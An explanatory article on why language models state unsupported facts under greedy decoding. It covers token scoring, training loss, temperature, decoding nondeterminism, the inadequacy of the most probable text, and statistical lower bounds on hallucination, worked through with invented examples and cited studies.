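# Why language models produce fluent but unsupported statements under greedy decoding

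## How a language model chooses its next word, and what counts as unsupported

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that could come next. A second, much simpler procedure picks one and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way. The answers are nearly always fluent, but some contain dates, citations or biographical details for which the model had no basis. Researchers usually call such output hallucination, though they disagree about what the term covers.

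In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday, and requested an answer only if the date was known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Three different dates look like the result of chance, and chatbots do normally pick each word by a weighted random draw. Under greedy decoding, the program instead picks the most probable continuation at every step, so the same prompt should always yield the same date. That date may well still be invented. Greedy decoding is useful for studying the problem because, without the random draw, the explanation has to lie in the probabilities themselves and in the rule of always taking the largest.

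### From the prompt to a score for every token

Suppose a little-known botanist, Edda Marwick, was born in Peebles, and the only record of her birthplace is a handwritten parish register that is not in any model's training text. (Marwick and the scores below are invented.) A user types "The botanist Edda Marwick was born in the Scottish town of" and lets the model continue the sentence.

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may split into several, such as "Mar" and "wick". The set of possible tokens is fixed in advance and typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on how these systems generate text. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, so the prompt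 becomes a table with one row per token. A stack of layers then updates the rows, one layer after another. The row at a given position and layer is called a hidden state, and it is the model's numerical representation of the text up to that position.

Information moves between positions by self-attention. From each row the model computes three shorter vectors, by multiplying the row with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position is compared with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value flows in. For all positions at once,

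$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Models that generate text also block every position from using later ones. Hydari and Iqbal work through a case with three tokens and keys of length two. The last token's query gives products of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 with the three keys; after division by √2 and the softmax, the weights come to about 31, 44 and 25 percent, and the output is the average of the three value vectors in those proportions. In the Marwick prompt, the same operation lets the row for the final "of" take in material from "botanist", "born", "Scottish" and "town".

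A feed-forward layer follows attention and handles each position separately. It multiplies the row by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the row. A large model repeats this pair of layers dozens of times.

Only the last row of the last layer matters for the next token. Call this final hidden state h. The model stores an output vector w_i for every token i in its vocabulary, along with a constant b_i that some models omit, and computes

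$$z_i = w_i^{\top}h + b_i$$

The result z_i is the token's logit, its raw score. A token gets a high logit when its output vector points in roughly the same direction as h. After the Marwick prompt, h can contain a lot of information about what belongs in the gap, since the prompt calls for a Scottish town. Names of Scottish towns will therefore score much higher than "Tuesday". But nothing in the training text could have linked Marwick to Peebles specifically, and no step of the computation checks the sentence against a register of births.

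### What training rewards

All these matrices start out as random numbers. Training adjusts them on an enormous body of text, using a measure of error called cross-entropy. For a text of N tokens x_1 to x_N, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that came next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If a document continues with "Hawick" and the model gave it a probability of 0.293, the loss is 1.23, whereas a probability of 0.9 would have given a loss of 0.11. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss. Kalai and colleagues write this objective over whole texts instead of single tokens, which is equivalent because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

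The formula contains the observed text and the model's probabilities but no term for truth. If the document was wrong about Hawick, the loss is still 1.23 and the adjustment is the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, contrasts this with ordinary machine learning, in which a program learns to tell cats from dogs using labelled pictures. The sentences in a training corpus are not labelled true or false. Truth does affect the loss indirectly. Where people have written the correct answer many times and wrong ones rarely, a model that predicts the text well will also tend to give the correct answer, but there is no such text for Marwick.

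### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

To turn logits into probabilities, the model applies the softmax function, usually with an adjustable number T, the temperature:

$$p_T(i)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding skips the draw and takes the top token,

$$x_{t+1}=\arg\max_i\; p(i \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

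then adds it to the text and starts the next step from there.

Suppose that four towns are the only serious candidates after the Marwick prompt, and that each is a single token.

| Candidate | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 (greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelso | 2.0 | 0.358 | 0.460 | 1 |
| Hawick | 1.8 | 0.293 | 0.308 | 0 |
| Peebles | 1.5 | 0.217 | 0.169 | 0 |
| Selkirk | 1.0 | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0 |

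Halving the temperature doubles every gap between the scaled logits, which shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token but never changes the order of the candidates. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software offering "temperature zero" usually treats it as a special case and switches to greedy decoding. If tokens tie exactly for the highest logit, a fixed rule then picks one, typically the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary.

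With sampling at temperature 1, this model would write the right answer, "Peebles", about 22 times in 100. At temperature 0.5 it would do so 17 times, and under greedy decoding it never would. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the top-ranked token, which is wrong here, without adding any information about Marwick. The same change would have helped if the logits had ranked the right token first.

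Greedy decoding outputs the most probable word at each step but not its probability. The reader therefore sees the same sentence, "Edda Marwick was born in the Scottish town of Kelso", whether "Kelso" had a probability of 0.36 or 0.99.

### From base model to assistant

A model trained only to predict text is a base model. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, as a quiz sheet would. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training it, first on examples of good responses and then, commonly, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more probable. Post-training changes the logits but not how decoding works. According to Kalai and colleagues, it reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but can also worsen a model's calibration, the match between its probabilities and how often it is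 right.

Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, or to reply with something like "I don't know" instead of an answer. An abstention is another string of tokens, so it is always among the possible outputs. When asked where Marwick was born, an assistant under greedy decoding will abstain only if, at the first token where the possible replies differ, the token that leads to "I don't know" has a higher logit than any token that leads to a town. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but would fail at the basic task of modelling language.

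### False, unsupported, or contrary to the prompt

A statement is false if it conflicts with the world, and unsupported if nothing in the prompt or in what the training text established backs it up. A statement can also contradict the prompt, whether or not it is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, gives simple examples of statements that have one of these faults but not another.

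Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023, and a user asks it at the end of 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers "Tokyo". This is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training text, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. Another user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and a model describes the shop's unusual collection of novels. Bang and colleagues call this unsupported description an extrinsic hallucination. A third user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, even though the Games did take place there.

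The answer "Kelso" for Marwick is false and unsupported. "Peebles" would have been true but still unsupported, because the model would have guessed it by luck. In a similar example from OpenAI, a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A test that checks only for correct answers would count that lucky guess as knowledge.

Much of the literature nonetheless defines hallucination by falsehood. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kalai and colleagues also study plausible falsehoods, but they mention a common alternative definition, output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. They argue that their lower bound on errors covers both, because they assume the training data contains no errors, and a false claim cannot be grounded in correct data. An ungrounded claim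 can still be true, however, as with a lucky guess. Real training text also contains errors, so a false claim such as a popular myth may have plenty of support in it.

The meaning of "hallucination" has also changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence, through summarisation, where it covered anything the source document did not support, even if true, to the present broad sense of factual error. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries may call that a hallucination by the older standard, because it contradicts the source, while one who tests general knowledge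 may call it correct.

Liu and colleagues propose to settle such disputes by having each study state its reference for truth and a rule for handling conflicts between sources. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Claims that cannot be judged true or false from the reference count as "unknown", so some invented claims are not counted as hallucinations. In one of their examples, a model gives the fictional country of Freedonia a population of two million, and this claim is classed as unknown.

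Support is a stricter standard than truth and harder to check, because outsiders seldom know what a model's training text contained. To get around this, Bang and colleagues ask about material from Wikipedia, which they assume nearly all advanced models have trained on, and about things that do not exist, for which no reliable source could support an answer. Most other studies count wrong answers instead. These counts are a fair guide to unsupported output when guesses rarely succeed, but they become less accurate as guesses become more likely to be right.

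### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Greedy decoding is deterministic in theory, but the same service can return different texts for the same prompt at temperature zero. This happens because computer arithmetic rounds each intermediate result to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

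In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He traced how this reaches the user. A shared server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch sizes change with traffic, so the logits for an identical prompt shift very slightly. He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen model and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed after "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

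A shift this small changes the chosen token only when the top two tokens have almost equal logits. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model over 32,640 next-token predictions, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19 percent, and each time the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other. The rate depends on the number format. In a separate run, bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, gave 320 changes, and 32-bit arithmetic gave none.

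Even rare flips can substantially change a long answer, because every later token depends on the changed one. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one model that writes out long chains of reasoning, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. This variation makes test scores harder to compare.

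Rounding does not explain where unsupported content comes from. It can change the choice between tokens that the model scored almost equally, but it cannot move an unsupported name from far down the ranking to the top. Making the arithmetic consistent makes the output repeatable, even when the birthplace it gives is invented. If Kelso and Hawick had been nearly tied as Marwick's birthplace, other traffic on the server might have affected which one the model gave, but it would have had no grounds for either.

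## Why the most probable token can be wrong

Choosing the most probable token at each step minimizes the chance of an error on that token. This is a sound reason for greedy decoding but a narrow one, because users want true answers and most answers span several tokens. Greedy decoding can make a defensible choice at every step and still produce an invented date, even when the model assigned far more probability to "I don't know" than to any single date.

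### What the top token guarantees

If q(i) is the true probability that token i comes next, then choosing token i is an error with probability 1 − q(i). This probability is smallest for the token with the largest q(i). *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller, 2026) applies this argument from Bayesian decision theory to language models. As long as the model's probabilities are good estimates, its most probable token is the one least likely to be wrong.

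A random draw cannot do better. It picks token i with probability q(i), and that pick is right with probability q(i), so its overall chance of success is

$$\sum_i q(i)^2 \;\le\; \max_i q(i)\,\sum_i q(i) \;=\; \max_i q(i)$$

The right-hand side is the success rate of greedy decoding. If the four probabilities for Marwick's birthplace were accurate for botanists like her, the top-ranked town would be right for about 36 of every 100 such people, and a random draw for about 28. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), which derives many decoding methods from a single optimisation problem, reaches the same rule. If the only goal is the highest average score, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring token, because moving any share to a lower-scoring one lowers the average.

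The guarantee covers which token comes next in text, not which statement is true. Fingscheidt and colleagues treat fewer token errors as a gain in truthfulness, but their example only weakly supports this. They asked a small Llama 3 model which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig. The right answer is the Oker. When the model could draw from a wide range of tokens, it produced the misspelling "Ocker". As the range narrowed, it answered with the Oste and then the Oder, both real rivers elsewhere in Germany, although the Oder answer went on to deny that the river flows through Braunschweig.

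Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that even probabilities that perfectly match the frequencies of tokens in text can favour a false statement if it is a plausible continuation.

### When greedy decoding finds the right answer

Let the right answer to prompt x consist of the tokens y_1 to y_n. Leaving ties aside, greedy decoding writes it exactly when

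$$p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) \;>\; p(v \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

for every other token v and at every step t. Only the ranking matters. The right token may have a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, provided that it leads each time.

If a question has a one-token answer, and the model assigns 40 percent probability to the right token and 1 percent to each of sixty wrong ones, sampling errs 60 percent of the time, while greedy decoding always picks the right token. Greedy decoding's advantage grows with the length of the answer. If the right answer has four tokens, each the most probable at its step with 40 percent probability, sampling produces the whole answer only about 2.6 percent of the time (0.4⁴), while greedy decoding still always produces it.

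If a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 45 percent, the right answer 40 percent, and various other wrong answers the remaining 15 percent, sampling errs 60 percent of the time. Greedy decoding errs every time, because the errors are concentrated on one answer that is more likely than the right one. If the same 60 percent were spread over many wrong answers, each less likely than the right one, greedy decoding would always be correct.

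Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, use spelling to illustrate a case where the most probable text is a good one. Their example is a model that has perfectly learned a training set of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Sampling from this model produces about ten misspellings per story, and a clean story only about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9¹⁰⁰). Yet the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any misspelling, so the most probable story contains no misspellings.

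### An unknown birthday, worked through

In this example with invented probabilities, a user asks, "When is Edda Marwick's birthday?" The model has no information about the date. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.30 and divides the remaining 0.70 equally among the 365 dates of an ordinary year, so each date gets about 0.0019. As a whole answer, "I don't know" is more than 150 times as probable as any single date.

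Suppose that every date answer begins with "On", as in "On 14 March", and that the abstention begins with "I". The probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that begin with it:

$$p(\text{On}) = 365 \times \frac{0.70}{365} = 0.70, \qquad p(\text{I}) = 0.30$$

Greedy decoding picks "On", which is the best prediction of the first token because it is wrong only 30 percent of the time. But this choice rules out "I don't know" and leaves 365 equally probable dates. The day of the month comes next. The days from 1 to 28 occur in all twelve months, so they tie as the most probable at 12/365 each, and a tie-breaking rule, or in a real model a tiny difference in logits, decides between them. The month is then one of twelve equally probable options. The finished date is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7 percent of the time.

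Sampling does better here than greedy decoding. It abstains in 30 percent of cases and otherwise writes a random date, so its error rate is 0.70 × 364/365, or about 69.8 percent. A program that compared whole answers would always abstain and so never state a wrong date. Greedy decoding did better than sampling in the 40-percent case, where the wrong answers were also scattered. Here the scattered answers share a first word, so their probabilities add up at that word, before the model chooses between them.

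Changing the answer format can undo this. In the prompt that led DeepSeek-V3 to invent three birthdays, Kalai and colleagues asked for only a day and month, such as 03-07. Date answers then have no common opening word. If the two digits of the day form one token, the most common days cover 12 dates each, so no date opening has a probability above 0.70 × 12/365, about 0.023. The token "I" has a probability of 0.30, so greedy decoding abstains. If the software instead splits numbers into single digits, the most probable date opening is "1", which begins 120 of the 365 dates and has a probability of 0.230. "I" is still more probable, but by a much smaller margin.

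In general, as the table shows, if k of the 365 dates share the most common opening, greedy decoding produces "I don't know" only when that answer's probability exceeds k/(365 + k).

| What the program compares | Dates sharing the most common opening | Probability of that opening | Result in the example | "I don't know" wins if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word, "On" | 365 | 0.700 | Invented date | 50% |
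| First digit | 120 | 0.230 | Abstention | 24.7% |
| Two-digit day | 12 | 0.023 | Abstention | 3.2% |
| Whole answer | 1 | 0.0019 | Abstention | 0.3% |

A model that does not know a date can therefore either invent one or abstain, depending on how the answer is phrased and split into tokens. In practice, a bare format does not prevent invented dates, as DeepSeek-V3's three answers show. Those answers came from an ordinary chat service, which normally samples, and even a model that abstained 30 percent of the time would give three dates in a row about 34 percent of the time.

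This pooling is a separate cause of error from the one Kalai and colleagues analyse. Their lower bound applies to the total probability a model gives to errors, whatever procedure produces the text, and they regard word-by-word generation as no more statistically significant than people speaking one word at a time. In the birthday example that total is 69.8 percent, and greedy decoding raises the error rate to 99.7 percent without changing the model. Their analysis also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, which the date format in their prompt ensures. They expect more errors when a fact has several wordings.

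### The best next token and the best whole text

The birthday example is a case of a general mismatch. Choosing the largest token probability at each step need not give the largest product, which is the probability of the whole text:

$$\arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_n} \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

can differ from the text that greedy decoding builds, because each choice changes the factors available later. Statisticians call the most probable whole text the mode. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the weakness as overlooking high-probability words that come only after a lower-probability one. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, adds that greedy decoding never revises a token it has already written. Beam search, which carries several partial texts forward at once, reduces the problem without removing it.

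Greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable complete text (the mode) if that text has a probability above one half. All other texts together then have a probability below one half, so each token of the mode is the most probable choice at its step. This guarantee applies when a model assigns nearly all its probability to a short answer in a fixed wording, but not when it spreads the probability over many answers or phrasings.

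It is hard to measure how often greedy decoding misses the most probable text in current systems, because nobody can list all possible texts. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for this in a tightly constrained puzzle. For OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, the log-probability of the greedy answer was 19.8 higher than that of the alternative, and the greedy answer was also correct. The paper found no sign that the model gave a higher probability to a better answer than to the one it produced. It limits this conclusion to well-defined problems and suggests that greedy decoding may miss better answers when there are more possible solutions or the model's knowledge is incomplete. The unknown birthday meets both conditions. Being more probable than one alternative also does not prove that the greedy answer was the most probable text.

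### Why the most probable text is no remedy

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Before chatbots became common, machine translation researchers tried searching for it more thoroughly, and the results were poor.

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output. Because adding a token can only lower a text's probability, the search can abandon any partial translation that becomes less probable than the best complete one found so far. In a test on 2,169 English sentences translated into German, the most probable output was an empty translation for 51.8 percent of them. Greedy decoding missed the most probable output for 73.6 percent of the sentences, yet its translations were reasonable. It scored 29.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, while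 the exact search scored 2.1.

Greedy decoding thus worked partly because it failed to find the most probable translation, which it is meant to approximate. Stahlberg and Byrne attributed this to the model, which in their view did not properly represent whether a translation conveys the content of the source. Ruling out very short outputs did not solve the problem, since the search then tended to return translations just above the minimum length.

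Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the decoding rule. They drew 1,000 random translations for each sentence from models for several language pairs. On text similar to the training data, the distinct translations covered on average between 16.4 and 57.8 percent of the total probability, depending on the pair. For Nepali and Sinhala, on text from a different domain, the figure was below 1 percent. Probability was spread so thinly that the mode, the single most probable translation, was "essentially arbitrary". When the 1,000 samples included an empty translation, it appeared only 1.2 times on average. They called the mode's failure to represent good translations the inadequacy of the mode.

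Aboulalaâ explains the result by each rule's goal. Choosing the most probable translation is optimal if only an exact match earns credit, so that a translation with one synonym changed counts as a complete failure. Eikema and Aziz tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which has a more forgiving goal. They sampled 30 translations and kept the one most similar, on average, to the others. This performed about as well overall as the standard search method of the time, and an empty translation is unlikely to be chosen because it resembles none of the others.

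The problem persisted in larger, general-purpose models. Yoshida and colleagues extended the exact search to LLaMA-7B, an openly available base model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and ran it on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7 percent of them. It was empty for 16 percent with Alpaca and 7.7 percent with Guanaco, two assistants that other developers had post-trained from LLaMA. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA's mode was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer. In the two assistants, most of the empty modes came from open-ended requests.

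They traced the pattern to rare faults in the training data and argued that even a perfect model would show it. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead, such as an empty text. Each good abstract then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If the bad examples make up more than about 8 in 10³⁰ of the data, one of the ten bad outputs will be the mode, the single most probable output. With only 20 good outputs, as for a simple sentence to translate, bad examples could make up nearly a third of the data without any bad output becoming the mode. Their measurements fit this account. The mode was empty more often for prompts with longer reference answers, although the probability of an empty output stayed level or fell.

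*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey, reports that other researchers favour a different explanation, in which the leading texts have so little probability that small estimation errors decide which one ranks first. The two explanations are compatible, since both start from probability spread over many good texts. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) report in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* that text probability is also still a poor guide to quality when large language models translate. They improved the match by training directly for correlation between probability and quality, with 2,000 examples per translation direction.

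The empty translation and "I don't know" are each the most probable whole text for the same reason. A short stock reply has all its probability in one string, while the probability of a substantive answer is divided among many phrasings. In the birthday example this favours the honest reply, because the model has no information about the date. But suppose the model gives a correct explanation a total probability of 95 percent, spread evenly over 1,000 phrasings, and gives "I don't know" the other 5 percent. Each phrasing then has a probability of 0.095 percent, so "I don't know" is again the most probable whole text. Searching for the most probable text would therefore suppress invented dates, but also much of what the model could correctly explain.

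### One answer in several wordings

Equally good wordings can compete for probability even when answers are short. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied multiple-choice tests in which a program scores each option by its probability as a continuation of the question. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", an equally good answer that isn't listed, which leaves little for "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranked "Canada" higher when "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A."

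Their correction divides an option's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:", so that a rare wording does not count against an answer. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0 to 66.7 percent on a test of common sense. It fell from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on the easier part of ARC, another science test. Higher scores alone do not prove that competing wordings caused the original errors.

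In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) calculated an upper limit on how often competition between wordings could change a model's answer. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if those were all synonyms for "puddle", their combined total with "puddle" would be 0.45, still less than 0.55. For models trained to follow instructions, given a prompt that listed the options and included two worked examples, this competition could have changed at most 5 percent of predictions. The effect is therefore small where the prompt fixes the form of the answer, but the tests don't establish how large it is in free text.

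In free text, greedy decoding can choose a wrong answer when the right one has several wordings that begin with different tokens. Suppose that, for the question about North America, a model gives the first tokens "USA", "United" and "America" probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, and all three lead to the right country. "Canada" has 0.25, and the rest is spread over other tokens. Greedy decoding writes "Canada", even though the right country has a total probability of 0.55.

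The probability of abstaining can also be split across different first tokens. In the birthday example with single-digit tokens, "I" had a probability of 0.30 and "1" had 0.230. If the model instead divides that 0.30 among abstentions that begin with "I" (0.20), "Sorry" (0.06) and "Unknown" (0.04), then "1" becomes the most probable token and the program writes a date.

Greedy decoding can thus go wrong in two opposite ways: it adds up different answers that share an opening, and it divides a single answer whose wordings begin differently. Comparing meanings would avoid both. For each meaning m, a program would add up the probabilities of all the texts y that express it,

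$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\text{expresses}\, m} p(y \mid x)$$

and choose the largest total. It would then name the United States and abstain on the birthday, and it would give the correct explanation with a thousand phrasings.

The sum cannot be computed exactly because no one can list every wording. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) approximate it in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They trained five variants of each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters, grouped the candidate answers by meaning and added up the probabilities in each group. The system gave a single answer only if the lowest probability that any variant gave to that answer's meaning was higher than the highest probability that any variant gave to a rival meaning.

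On trivia questions with a supporting passage, the same rule applied to first tokens almost never selected one, because one variant began its answers in lower case and the others used capitals. When applied to meanings, the rule could still select one, with high accuracy. Without the passage, the answers it selected by meaning were 19 to 39 percentage points more accurate than its best answers over all questions. That gain comes largely from selecting questions the models could answer, so it does not measure the benefit of grouping by meaning alone.

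Even an exact comparison of meanings can give a wrong answer if the model's probabilities are wrong. In the Marwick example, each of the four Scottish towns had one wording and one token, so no probability was pooled or split, but "Kelso" still came first. That error came from what the model learned. Kalai and colleagues tie the frequency of such errors to facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

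## Facts that appear rarely in the training text

Language models rarely misspell common words but often invent birthdays, even though both results come from the same training on the same text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples and apply to new sentences. A birthday is a separate fact about one person, so the model can learn it only from text that states it.

### Patterns and arbitrary facts

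The word "receive" appears in a great many sentences, nearly always with the same spelling, and each one helps the model spell it correctly in a new sentence. Arithmetic also follows rules, so a model that has learned the order of numbers can correctly write 572 < 120523 even if its training text never contained that inequality. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) calls such facts systematic. Arbitrary facts do not follow from other facts by any rule, so the birthdays of ten thousand other people do not help a model work out Edda Marwick's.

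The model still learns from those other birthdays that the answer is a day and a month, written in one of a few standard ways, so a date it invents looks just like a real one. It can learn the correct date only from text that gives Marwick's birthday.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed the two kinds of learning separately in a small model. They invented 64,000 people, gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city, and trained the model on freshly worded biographies. The model first learned what the biographies had in common, such as which cities occur as birthplaces. Its score then plateaued at the level of an ideal predictor with no information about any individual. The model began to link people to their own details only after this plateau.

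The flat stretch lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During this period, the attention layers were learning to use the person's name to predict a detail. When the researchers supplied attention patterns from an already trained model, the flat stretch disappeared. A model whose training stopped partway through the flat stretch would write fluent biographies in which every personal detail was a guess.

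### Estimating how much the text leaves out

A training text can be used to estimate how common the facts missing from it are, even though nobody can list them. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a tiny training text states a birthday ten times: Albert Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of three town councillors once each. The councillors' birthdays are singletons, facts that appear exactly once, and they make up 30 percent of the statements. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore that 30 percent of future birthday statements from the same source will concern people whose birthday the text has not given. This is because a statement hidden at random can stand in for the next one to arrive. If we hide one of the ten, there is a 30 percent chance that it is a singleton, in which case the other nine do not give that person's birthday.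 The estimate is very rough with ten statements, but it becomes accurate as the text grows.

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to derive a minimum rate of hallucination, by which they mean plausible false statements. In their simplified setting, every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model generates text without a prompt. If 30 percent of true text concerns facts absent from the training documents, then about 30 percent of the output from a model whose probabilities match the text must also be statements absent from those documents. The model has no basis for distinguishing the true ones, and false ones vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 30 percent is false.

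For a training text of n documents, with probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{singletons}}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Kalai and Vempala use the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where and when. Suppose there are a million such posts, half of which state something that appears nowhere else, and a million possible falsehoods for every true fact. A perfectly calibrated model would then have a hallucination rate of at least 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49 percent. The result assumes that, after training, all the unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If some people eat the same lunch every day, a model could learn the habit and make fewer errors.

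### Judging a reply and writing one

This first bound did not account for prompts, or for replies such as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in their 2025 preprint, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their proof relates writing a valid reply to judging whether a given reply is valid.

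The judging test has two equal halves. One half consists of valid replies from true text, and the other of plausible wrong replies chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a reply if it gives that reply a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong replies, and otherwise rejects it. Let err be the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv the share of test replies that it misjudges (iiv stands for "is it valid"), and |V| the number of valid replies. Then

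$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the replies it accepts and the share of true text those replies make up.

Marwick's unknown birthday is a small case. Suppose that in true text the question is followed by the right date 70 percent of the time and by "I don't know" the other 30 percent, but the date is missing from the training sample. As in the earlier example, the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.30 and each of the 365 dates about 0.0019. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.0027. Only "I don't know" exceeds it, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up 35 percent of the test. So err_iiv is 0.35. "I don't know" has a probability of 0.30 in both the model and true text, so δ is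 zero. There are two valid replies and 364 wrong ones, so the bound is 0.70 − 0.005, or 69.5 percent. The actual error rate under sampling is 69.8 percent.

This example also shows why the inequality holds. All 365 dates fall below the threshold. In true text, their total probability is 0.70, all of it on the right date. A calibrated model must give these dates the same total, but it cannot distinguish the right date from the others, so it spreads the 0.70 evenly. The right date gets 0.0019, and the wrong dates get the other 0.698.

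### Why training keeps δ small

Full calibration means that a model's probabilities match how often it is right at every level of probability. The bound requires only a weaker form of calibration, where two totals match at a single threshold.

Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training brings the model's total probability for the replies above the threshold closer to those replies' share of true text. Suppose that these replies make up 70 percent of true text, but the model gives them a total probability of only 0.60, so δ is 0.10. Scaling their probabilities up to a total of 0.70, and all the others down to a total of 0.30, lowers the average cross-entropy loss by about 0.02. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, so a model flexible enough to make the change should end up with a small δ.

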